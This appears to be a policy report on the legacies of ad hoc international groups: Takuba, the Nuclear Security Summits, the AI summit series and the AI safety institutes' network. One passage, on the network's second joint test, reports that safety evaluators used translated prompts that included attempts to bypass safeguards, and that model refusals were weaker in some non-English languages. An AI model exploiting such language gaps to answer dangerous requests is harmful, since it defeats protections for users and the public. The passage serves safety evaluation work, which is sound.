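Takuba's members were not equally free to stay. A small contingent from Estonia or the Czech Republic could hardly operate without French support, so when France decided to leave, the others had to leave too. The quick exit mostly hurt people outside the coalition. The Swedish military says that Takuba and its Malian partners had temporarily driven one of the most violent groups out of their area, and that Swedish units saw combat in nearly every operation. The World points out that the threat was still there when the troops left.

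### What Takuba left in Europe

The European members had fallen out with Mali but not with one another, so any legacy is more likely to be in Europe. The Independent reported that the French military called the force a "strategic and tactical success" whose lessons could help future operations. Tull did not assess its military results but considered it a political success because northern and eastern European governments had been willing to fight for a southern European priority, which many people had thought unlikely.

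Reykers and Rieker (2024) give a less favorable assessment in *Ad hoc coalitions in European security and defence*. They found that short-term pragmatism drove both Takuba and the Hormuz mission. Soldiers' practical experience gradually led to plans for the coalitions and the EU to support each other, but political quarrels often prevented formal integration. The coalitions therefore seem to have left a modest habit of cooperation among military staffs, but no successor institution.

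Later events give little reason to think that Takuba was more than a temporary group. When Tull wrote, parts of the force seemed likely to move from Mali to neighbouring Niger. No new Takuba formed there, and French troops left Niger too at the end of 2023, after another coup. A few months after Romania said it would join Takuba, France offered to send troops to Romania as part of NATO. Tull uses this to illustrate how defence ties grow, but doesn't claim that Romania's decision led to the French offer. Russia's military build-up around Ukraine would have been enough reason for France to make it.

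Governments may also have been drawn to these groups partly because they would leave no institution behind. According to an article for the Network for Strategic Analysis, one advantage governments see in ad hoc coalitions is that they set no precedent for future crises. A government can join one without committing to join another.

Governments replaced neither the Six-Party Talks nor Takuba, although both left their problem unsolved. In both cases, the dispute was with a government whose cooperation the task required. A new force in Mali would have needed the junta's consent, and new disarmament talks would have needed North Korea's participation. By contrast, when the United States turned against the International Refugee Organization, other governments could still find somewhere to house refugees.

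### Gift baskets at the Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The summits aimed to prevent terrorists from sabotaging nuclear plants or stealing highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which they might use to build a bomb.

A communiqué that more than 50 governments must accept tends to commit them to little, so the organisers encouraged smaller groups to go further. These groups issued "gift baskets", which were joint statements promising action on one subject, such as the security of nuclear transport or the danger from insiders at nuclear sites. Signing was voluntary, and one reluctant government could not block the others.

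At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, for example, 35 states promised to meet the intent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's main guidance on nuclear security, though each could decide how. The IAEA then published the pledge as an information circular, a document it sends to all its members, and any member could join. The summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* (2016) recounts this history and builds on the pledge with commitments on staff competence.

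A circular keeps the text of a promise public after the summit has ended and lets countries that were never invited sign up. It doesn't make the promise binding, because the agency only passes on a message from governments. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, counts 11 circulars that came from the summits.

Governments also made practical progress. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) credits the summits with driving 15 countries to eliminate their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. In the two years before the last summit, the United States removed about 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from ten countries or confirmed its disposal, according to the *Fact Sheet* (Nuclear Security Summit 2016, 2016). More governments also ratified a 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection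 of Nuclear Material that requires states to protect their nuclear materials and facilities. The amendment did not enter into force until 2016.

These results are unusually durable for a series of voluntary meetings, because uranium that has left a country cannot be stolen there, even if its government loses interest in nuclear security.

### The planned ending

Leaders knew beforehand that the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit would be the last in the series. They approved action plans for five existing organisations and initiatives: the United Nations, the IAEA, INTERPOL, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The first three are formal organisations. The Global Initiative was an informal group led jointly by the United States and Russia. The Global Partnership, which began in the G8, funds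 and coordinates security projects.

Some gift baskets also named a body to receive their work. In the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Nuclear Training and Support Centres*, the signatories agreed to carry out their pledge with a sub-group of the Global Partnership.

The leaders also promised a high-level group to continue the work, as World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series* (2016) reported. This became the Nuclear Security Contact Group. Its founding text, the IAEA's *Statement of Principles of the Nuclear Security Contact Group* (2016), lists 40 governments, INTERPOL and the United Nations. China and India joined. Russia, which had stayed away from the 2016 summit, is not on the list.

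Each member was to appoint a senior official. The officials would meet once a year during the IAEA's General Conference, check whether governments were keeping their summit promises, watch for new problems and stay in touch with industry and outside experts. They could also recommend another summit to their leaders. Canada was the first convener, and any country that shared the group's goals could join. The text did not provide for staff or a budget.

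On paper, the summits' handover was careful, with a list of successors, written tasks for each and a group of officials to oversee them.

### What governments have kept up since 2016

Holgate and Neakrase both concluded that much of the handover failed. Holgate led American preparations for the summits, and Neakrase works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for stronger nuclear security. They have reasons to praise the summits and to ask for more attention now, so their judgement is more persuasive than the same one from an opponent of the summits would be.

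| What the summits left or strengthened | Condition in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Contact Group | Dormant since the pandemic |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Suspended; governments created a new forum in its place |
| Global Partnership | Active, but now concentrates on chemical and biological threats |
| IAEA conferences on nuclear security | Continue, with the next due in 2028; ministers failed to agree on a declaration in 2024 |
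| Gift baskets published as circulars | Most are dormant; three still produce regular work |
| Amended Convention on Physical Protection | In force; next review conference in 2027 |

The Contact Group had trouble keeping senior officials involved even before the pandemic, according to Neakrase. Its design helps explain this. Forty governments shared the responsibility, so no single one would take much blame if the group faded. Its annual meeting, held alongside another conference, was easy to skip, and the group had no staff to follow up with members between meetings.

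Governments lead all three active circulars. Belgium and the United States lead on insider threats, and their symposium in March 2024 attracted participants from more than 50 countries. Britain leads on transport. Norway leads on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, with a fourth international symposium planned for March 2026. These circulars show that a voluntary promise can remain in use for a decade without a summit. But three cases can't prove that having a lead country keeps a pledge active, since governments may volunteer to lead pledges that already have support.

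The treaty has held up best under political conflict. At a review conference in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its parties still adopted a substantive document by consensus. A majority then asked the IAEA to convene another conference. The summits sped up the ratifications that brought the amendment into force, but governments had negotiated its terms years earlier.

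Even after a planned handover, a temporary group can lose its legacy if the members of the organization that takes over its work fall out. The summits gave the Global Initiative an action plan, but the United States and Russia later became unable to lead it together, and its members suspended it. The Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism replaced it.

The formal organisations have also struggled. Before the pandemic, the IAEA sent five or six expert missions a year to review how well countries protected their nuclear materials, but in 2024 it sent three. Holgate reports that fewer donors are supporting the agency's nuclear security fund. One former summit host has said openly that its focus on nuclear security is over.

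The end of the summits does not explain all of this. Since 2016 only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable materials, compared with the 15 that Neakrase credits to the summits. But the willing countries probably went first, and Holgate writes that those still holding civilian highly enriched uranium seem unwilling or unable to give it up. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine would also have drawn leaders' attention away from a fifth or sixth summit. Holgate considers some loss of attention natural, partly because the earlier work permanently reduced many risks. Governments have to manage most of the remaining risks indefinitely, which suits a permanent body better than a series of summits.

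Some regular contact continues below the level of ministers. NTI has held an unofficial dialogue among governments, industry and experts since 2012. Its 18th meeting, in Addis Ababa in July 2025, brought together more than 30 people from 22 countries, according to NTI's *Participants in 18th Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Sound the Alarm* (2025). The 1540 Committee oversees a Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A note from the committee (2025) describes another meeting, in Austria that year, where participants discussed AI and small reactors and suggested topics for their next meeting. Neither series needs a summit, although NTI's depends on a private organisation to convene it.

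Governments also still use the gift basket method. When ministers could not agree on a declaration at the IAEA's 2024 conference, more than 70 countries supported a statement by its co-presidents. At least 25 countries joined each of two smaller joint statements on nuclear energy and security, which the IAEA published as circulars. Neakrase thinks governments still use the method too little, and suggests it for the 2027 and 2028 conferences if they cannot reach consensus there either.

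## What have the AI safety summits left behind?

Unlike the Nuclear Security Summits, the AI summits have no end date, so nobody has had to plan a handover. Governments have signed a declaration or statement at each of the four summits so far, but companies made the most specific promises, at Seoul in 2024.

### From safety to action to impact

| Summit | Focus | Participants | Support for the main text | Next steps |
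|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | 28 states and the European Union | All of them signed | An international scientific report; another summit in 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A group of about the same size | 27 states and the European Union; China attended but did not sign | Company safety frameworks, due by the Paris summit |
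| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, culture, trust and governance | France expected more than 90 countries | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined | New funding for public-interest AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, economic growth and social good | India expected more than 100 countries | 88 countries and international organisations | Voluntary cooperation under seven headings |

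Britain kept the Bletchley meeting small, with one day of talks between ministers and a second for a smaller group of leaders (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). China signed the declaration on the first day but did not take part in the second, when the leaders agreed a separate statement on testing AI models for safety.

In reactions to the summit that the University of Oxford collected in 2023, one academic objected that Britain had defined safety so narrowly that it was ignoring research on harms AI was already causing. Robert Trager, who later helped write the Oxford proposals for reforming the series, thought the summit had produced concrete outcomes, including the AI safety institutes.

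Britain and South Korea organised the Seoul summit together and kept the same format, with the leaders meeting by video. They added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France then made the event much larger and gave separate tracks to subjects such as the future of work.

The American and British governments refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. So part of Britain's complaint was that the summit had moved too far from the subject Britain had chosen for Bletchley.

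New Delhi was the first host in the Global South. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which has seven headings, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Only the heading on secure and trusted AI systems is close to the original purpose of the series. The others cover access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems.

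The number of signatories to the summits' main text grew from 29 to 88, while the text became less specific about severe risks. The summits took on more subjects but gained no authority over their participants, so this expansion was not spillover. Velasco and colleagues observe that the main focus has largely followed the host country's priorities. American politics probably mattered too, since the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit and had little interest in a safety agreement. But the Seoul summit had already widened the agenda the year before, so the change of president can't be the whole explanation.

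### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a framework for assessing its models for severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Velasco and colleagues call this the first genuinely global agreement among developers of advanced AI, because the signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China.

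METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had produced only a draft in time for the Paris summit. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) was among the 12, so the companies that published were a less international group than those that signed.

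Twelve out of 20 is a respectable result for a pledge without penalties, but the Seoul summit does not deserve credit for all twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the summit, so at most nine companies wrote their first framework after making the pledge. The deadline seems to have affected some of these, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit.

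Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether the company is following it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took several weeks to publish safety information about it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The companies and governments at Seoul had not appointed anyone to decide such disputes, so this one ended without a ruling.

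Later counts are less useful as a measure of what the summit achieved. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company that publishes one now may only be obeying the law. But Velasco and colleagues say that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. If so, Seoul's most lasting effect may be on rules that governments enforce elsewhere, much as the coal and steel treaty supplied legal text for the common market.

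### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In January 2026, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the government had prepared its offer with India's help and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin confirmed the choice in New Delhi in February. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host its own in 2028, according to WAM's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026).

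The hosts are settled, but the planned subject of the 2027 summit has kept changing. When Parmelin announced that Geneva would host, he said it would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In July Swiss officials named "stable and effective processes" for global discussions as a key priority, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). In August the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with prosperity as one priority and trustworthy, responsible and safe use as another. When Parmelin visited India in October, he said his government was still refining the thematic focus.

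That month, members of every group in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, asked for an agenda closer to Bletchley's. They wanted the talks to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

On 13 November Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government had rejected an earlier motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the motion's concerns. The government then agreed to accept the cross-party motions, which would instruct it to work at Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support an international network for independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat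 nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reported that the government gave no reason for accepting them and that the National Council still has to vote.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backs the motions, wants Geneva to be where the world negotiates rules for the greatest risks from critical AI systems, as Basel is for banks. He wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had become interested in the idea. But the motions can only oblige Switzerland to try. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, has said he wants minimal international regulation, and other governments have not promised to negotiate standards in Geneva.

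Switzerland also plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, rather than heads of state and government. This could make the talks better informed, but it could also weaken the pressure to agree. Velasco and colleagues credit leaders' presence at earlier summits with encouraging companies to take safety more seriously and helping negotiators obtain commitments.

### Staff, money, members and records

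The summit series has no secretariat of its own. A Swiss ministry is leading preparations for the Geneva summit with help from other departments, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, is coordinating the work. Her appointment is only for this summit, so the next host will have to assemble another team.

Each new host must also make basic decisions again. In spring 2026, months after Switzerland had finished preparing its bid, the Swiss communications office told an online meeting that the summit's format, scope and exact date were still open, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. This gives the host freedom, but governments and companies planning their work cannot know what the next summit will cover.

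The summits have no common budget either. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) estimates that the main event in Geneva will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Switzerland may accept sponsors but says their money will not influence the agenda or the political results. Because the host pays, other governments would lose no investment if the series stopped.

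The summits also have no membership rule. A government that attended one has no right to attend the next and no duty to report on what it promised.

Private organisations have taken on the job of keeping a record. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, promised to track commitments from all four summits. Its *Building Momentum* also announced regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. This work is useful, but a non-profit can only publish its findings and cannot pressure governments as the Financial Action Task Force can.

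In a consultation in April 2026, people who expect to take part in the Geneva summit said they wanted it to produce practical tools that would remain useful afterwards, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026).

The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul followed Bletchley after about six and a half months, Paris came nearly nine months later, and New Delhi a year after that. The gap before Geneva will be 16 months. Longer gaps would matter less if staff or a working group were active between summits.

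### The Oxford Martin memo

In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, 30 researchers and practitioners published a memo on how to make the summit series more permanent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, led the work. The contributors included Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, two Google DeepMind employees, several Chinese scholars, and Duncan Snidal, co-author of the dataset of informal organisations. Organisers of earlier summits joined a workshop. According to the memo, not every author agreed with every recommendation.

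Velasco and colleagues thought the early summits had succeeded but depended too heavily on the host. The host had to organise a complex event quickly, persuade companies and governments to make commitments, and understand advanced AI well enough to know what to ask for. Later hosts might not be able to do all this. The agenda could also drift as each host pursued its own interests, and other forums were competing for ministers' time.

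The memo's main proposal was to divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI and bring together a core group of countries, selected for their AI capabilities, expert talent, rules on AI or legal control over leading developers. The memo suggested 15 states and the European Union, among them the United States, China, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would take part, possibly as observers. Governments would pursue political declarations mainly on this track.

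Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest. It would include a larger group of countries, and the host would choose the agenda. A host could then hold a big event on jobs or culture without displacing the talks about severe risks.

The proposed secretariat was small. Velasco and colleagues compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
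|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination, as in the G7 | The host, perhaps with a small working group | Cheap and quick to adapt | Knowledge is easily lost between hosts |
| Hybrid | A core team kept for several summits, plus the host's own staff | Some continuity, while the host keeps its influence | Needs continuing money and coordination |
| Formal secretariat | A permanent and independent staff | The strongest continuity and tracking of promises | Slow to negotiate, costly and less flexible |

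They preferred the hybrid, which could grow if the summits took on more work. It would keep records and help new hosts without becoming a large bureaucracy. The memo does not estimate its cost or settle who would pay for it.

A secretariat would be easier to set up inside an existing organisation, as the Financial Action Task Force's was at the OECD. But China does not belong to the OECD, and Velasco and colleagues warn that this could undermine trust in a secretariat there. The summit organisers want China to take part, so they cannot easily copy that arrangement.

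A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, an arrangement the G20 already uses, would provide continuity at the political level. The three would plan their summits together, within a multi-year roadmap that a committee of Track 1 countries would keep up to date. Each host would still decide what its own summit produced. Track 1 countries would also select hosts two years in advance. Hosting would rotate between regions, and Track 1 countries in the region whose turn it was could bid.

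The last part of the plan was a yearly summit with a smaller meeting in between. At the smaller meeting, ministers and technical experts from the core countries would review scientific progress, check whether earlier promises had been kept and prepare for the next summit. After the Paris summit, De Zoete argued that "we can't wait 12 months", because companies were releasing new models every quarter, and called for summits every six months, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*.

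Velasco and colleagues described this as an unusual way to create an institution. Governments normally create an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then arranges the summits, as with the United Nations climate conferences. Here the summits came first, which made them easy to start, but Velasco and colleagues expected harder negotiations later if governments decided they needed a permanent structure.

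### What governments adopted

The memo called for governments to name the next three hosts and begin building a secretariat within six months, and to agree rules on participation within a year. In a 15 July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcomed the growth in participation and the announcement of hosts up to 2028. But they concluded that the series still relied on informal governance, host-set agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. The group, which includes some of the memo's authors, again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

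| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hosts named two years ahead | Met for the Emirates; Switzerland had 16 months |
| Core countries choose between bids | Not adopted |
| Troika of hosts | Partial: the next host is co-chair in Geneva, and Switzerland has worked with India |
| Semi-permanent core staff | Not adopted |
| Separate track for advanced AI | Not adopted |
| Yearly summits with interim technical meetings | Not adopted; Switzerland plans open consultations before Geneva |

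Governments have so far accepted the parts that require little of them and leave the host in charge. Sharing the chair with the next host may help, because the Emirates will see how Switzerland handles the negotiations and will know what remains unfinished. But this arrangement still gives no one the job of working for the series as a whole. Switzerland could not have hosted under the memo's suggested list, because it was not among the core countries.

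The paper judges governments against its authors' own plan, so it was likely to find fault with the summits where governments had ignored that advice. Its description of the summits is still consistent with what Switzerland has published about its preparations. It is much harder to know whether a stronger structure would have produced better results.

### Would a stronger institution help?

The original memo makes a good argument for keeping the series informal. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible format encouraged governments to join and gave hosts a reason to put in political effort, because each host could shape its summit to suit its own interests. Formal rules might have discouraged both. Negotiating a membership rule alone could have taken longer than Britain needed to organise the Bletchley summit.

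But Paris and New Delhi were just as informal, and neither produced a company deadline on severe risks comparable to Seoul's. Informality may have made the early results possible, but it was not enough to repeat them. Velasco and colleagues also suggest that the early results came about because the host countries' heads of government worked hard to get them. If so, a secretariat could preserve what a determined host achieves but could not replace the host.

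A permanent staff also could not have settled the disagreement in Paris. It might have circulated drafts earlier and warned France that Britain had objections, but it could not have persuaded the Trump administration to want an agreement on safety. It could more realistically record who had kept their promises. Even a few officials could do that, though governments and companies that had broken their promises would have little reason to pay for the work.

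A different objection to the two-track proposal concerns who gets to decide. AI will affect countries that do not build advanced models, and in New Delhi Parmelin urged smaller states to organise so that a few major powers did not control AI governance. The memo's suggested core group includes no country from Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which Britain invited to the original talks on advanced AI at Bletchley, would therefore lose their place in those talks.

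Velasco and colleagues accept that a small group would look like a rich countries' club, but think it would have a better chance of reaching concrete agreements. The Paris summit weakens their case, because the split there was among France, Britain and the United States, which would all belong to the core group. A small group might still do better on technical questions, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, where a few governments and companies have most of the knowledge.

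Others would rather strengthen existing international organisations than build a new one around the summits. Digital Watch's opinion article *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* argues that governments should equip these organisations with AI tools instead of sidelining them. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider made a milder version of the point in *From New Delhi to Geneva*. He listed the many forums that already discuss AI at the United Nations, the OECD and elsewhere, and said that Switzerland would do its best to bring them together.

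Unlike the summits, the United Nations has permanent staff and nearly every state as a member, including China and the countries outside the proposed core group. It has begun its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance since the first Oxford memo. Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to stay in regular contact with the United Nations but remain separate, because no other forum focused on the most capable systems and very large groups find it hard to agree.

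That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A summit with about 28 delegations and one subject did something the United Nations did not. A summit that seeks the support of 88 countries and organisations for a text on growth, skills, science and energy is much closer to what the United Nations already does, but without its staff or membership. If Switzerland takes up minimum standards for extreme risks in Geneva, the series would again have a subject that justifies a separate forum.

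## Have governments formed a habit of consulting on AI safety?

The AI summits have no permanent staff, so steady contact between governments is most likely to come from the Network, whose members are technical agencies with staff who can work together all year. Keohane and Nye's research on direct dealings between officials suggests that such contact can outlast the ministers who approved it. China is not a member of the Network, and the United States has dealt with China separately, mostly through trade negotiators.

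### From two institutes to ten members

Oliver Ilott of the British institute said in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", according to Digital Watch. Officials depended largely on companies to tell them what new models could do. Britain and the United States set up the first institutes so that public employees could test the models themselves.

Other governments followed, but they built different bodies. Britain gave its institute £100 million, while the American one started with $10 million inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Singapore gave the work to an existing research centre. Many members of Japan's institute worked there part-time and kept jobs in industry. Only the European Union's AI Office could enforce rules against companies. That power can make cooperation awkward, since a company may hesitate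 to show a research institute something that a regulator could later use against it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed but did not take seats of their own in the Network, and Kenya joined later. The Network therefore had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024.

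Some governments joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes before they had an institute. Australia announced its own in November 2025, a year after the network's San Francisco meeting. Membership may have encouraged Australia to create one, although its ministers also had domestic reasons.

Shortly before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that members concentrate on urgent work they could do better together than alone. They recommended that members decide which kinds of information to share and agree on what a company's safety framework should contain, since many companies had promised one in Seoul without a common idea of what it was. The Network began more modestly, by running the same tests on the same models.

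### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Llama 3.1 405B, a model made by Meta, on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's results |
| Second, February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Two openly available models, in ten languages | Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others |
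| Third, published July 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and Britain | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

The second exercise shows most clearly why governments might want to do this together. Developers often check a model's safeguards most thoroughly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Korean. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

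The participants then graded the answers twice, once with another language model and once with human reviewers. The two methods sometimes produced different grades, and their reliability varied between languages. An institute that used only the automatic grader could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about a model. Few governments employ people who can judge answers in all ten languages, so members have a practical reason to cooperate.

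In the third exercise, officials turned to agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Testing agents is harder than grading answers, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as a badly configured tool. The participants said they were mainly interested in these problems of method, not the models' scores. Governments therefore learned little new about which agents were dangerous.

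Japan's AI Safety Institute, which announced the reports on the second and third exercises, said ten countries took part. The reports name nine participants and do not include the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise under President Biden. President Trump took office in January 2025, just before the second exercise ended.

### Agreement on how to test

The United States was active again by December 2025, when it hosted the other members in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also state how uncertain their results are and consider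 different languages and cultures.

Few specialists would object to any of this, so the agreement alone is weak evidence of close cooperation. The five questions that members left open are more revealing, because several members went on to answer them. Singapore's institute wrote a paper on how to test a complete AI system, such as a customer service assistant, and not just the model inside it. Canada's addressed what evaluators should publish and what they should keep secret, and France's advised evaluators who have little time or money. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, mentions a fourth contribution to the series from the European Union's AI Office.

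Officials found a gap at a meeting in December, published it as an open question in February, and had papers on it by the time they met again in July. This is the division of labour one would expect from officials who consult regularly.

The July meeting took place in Seoul during another research conference. It coincided with the completion of the Network's first full guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models made by others. It covers automated evaluations, in which a computer program (often another language model) grades the answers.

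Some of the advice is practical. A model may do badly on a test only because the wording of the questions suits it poorly. Evaluators who want to find the limits of a model's abilities should adjust the wording until they get its best performance, and record every change. But they should grade different models by the same criteria, because otherwise the scores will reflect differences in grading. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement, since the multilingual exercise had exposed problems with automatic grading.

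The guidance leaves out much of what worries governments most, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, and it does not explain how to interpret results. An evaluator who followed all of it might still not know whether a model was safe to release.

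It is also unclear how much of the agreement is joint work. The guidance builds on a NIST draft, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the February text reflects many of the American centre's own efforts. The other members may have adopted American methods because they were good and already written. But they have put some effort into the result. When Australia published the guidance on a government website on 24 July, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) said the country's new institute had contributed.

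### Did the work change with the name?

The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name in San Diego. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable ways of evaluating AI. At the same meeting, Britain became the Network's coordinator, a job that includes helping to guide work on shared methods.

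In the nine months from November 2024, the Network's members carried out three joint testing exercises on real models. UK AISI's accounts of the Network's work in February and July 2026 describe meetings, papers and guidance, but no fourth exercise. If there has not been one, the Network has shifted some of its work from testing models to writing about testing.

The change of name probably did not cause this. The third exercise was already mostly about method, and its report came out five months before the San Diego meeting. Guidance is also a natural next step for a group whose members' tests have produced different results. However, writing a document together requires less trust than examining the same model and sharing the results, because a government can sign up to general advice on testing without sharing any of its important results.

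The subject may change again, because UK AISI says the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, which members last tested together in 2025.

### Has the contact survived changes of government?

All ten members of the Network were still on the list in July 2026, even though Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea had all changed their head of government since the Seoul summit of May 2024, some more than once. Ilott and Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the British and American institutes during the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have both left those posts, so contact between the institutes did not depend on their friendship.

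The new American administration was the hardest test, because it disliked the idea behind the institutes. In June 2025 it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CAISI to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says that CAISI takes part in the Network to encourage practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

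The Biden administration gave a different reason for cooperating, but US officials still came to the meetings. NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network, although the centre had a different name and a different president's support then. A new government that claims credit for its predecessor's project is less likely to abandon it. To keep the United States involved, the members had to find a purpose that Washington could accept, and measurement was easier to defend there than safety.

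In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, part of the centre's domestic work, which had about 280 member companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had never published records of the group's meetings or achievements, so outsiders could not tell what its members had been doing. The renamed consortium has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security.

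More recent news from Washington is worse for the Network. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported on 9 November that the American centre had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared it might soften its findings on risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons to suit the technology industry. Foreign institutes can keep exchanging methods with a centre that has no director, but if they believed politics had influenced its test results, they would have little use for them.

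The Network therefore passes an important part of the test for a habit of consultation. Officials have met at research conferences as well as at summits, continued each other's work between meetings, and kept doing so under new governments. It is harder to say whether they would tell each other something urgent or embarrassing, because none of their published work required it.

### Geneva, and then 28 months

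In November 2023 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold formal government talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

The presidents did reach one understanding in 2024. At a meeting that November, they agreed that people, not AI, must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave officials no regular work to continue.

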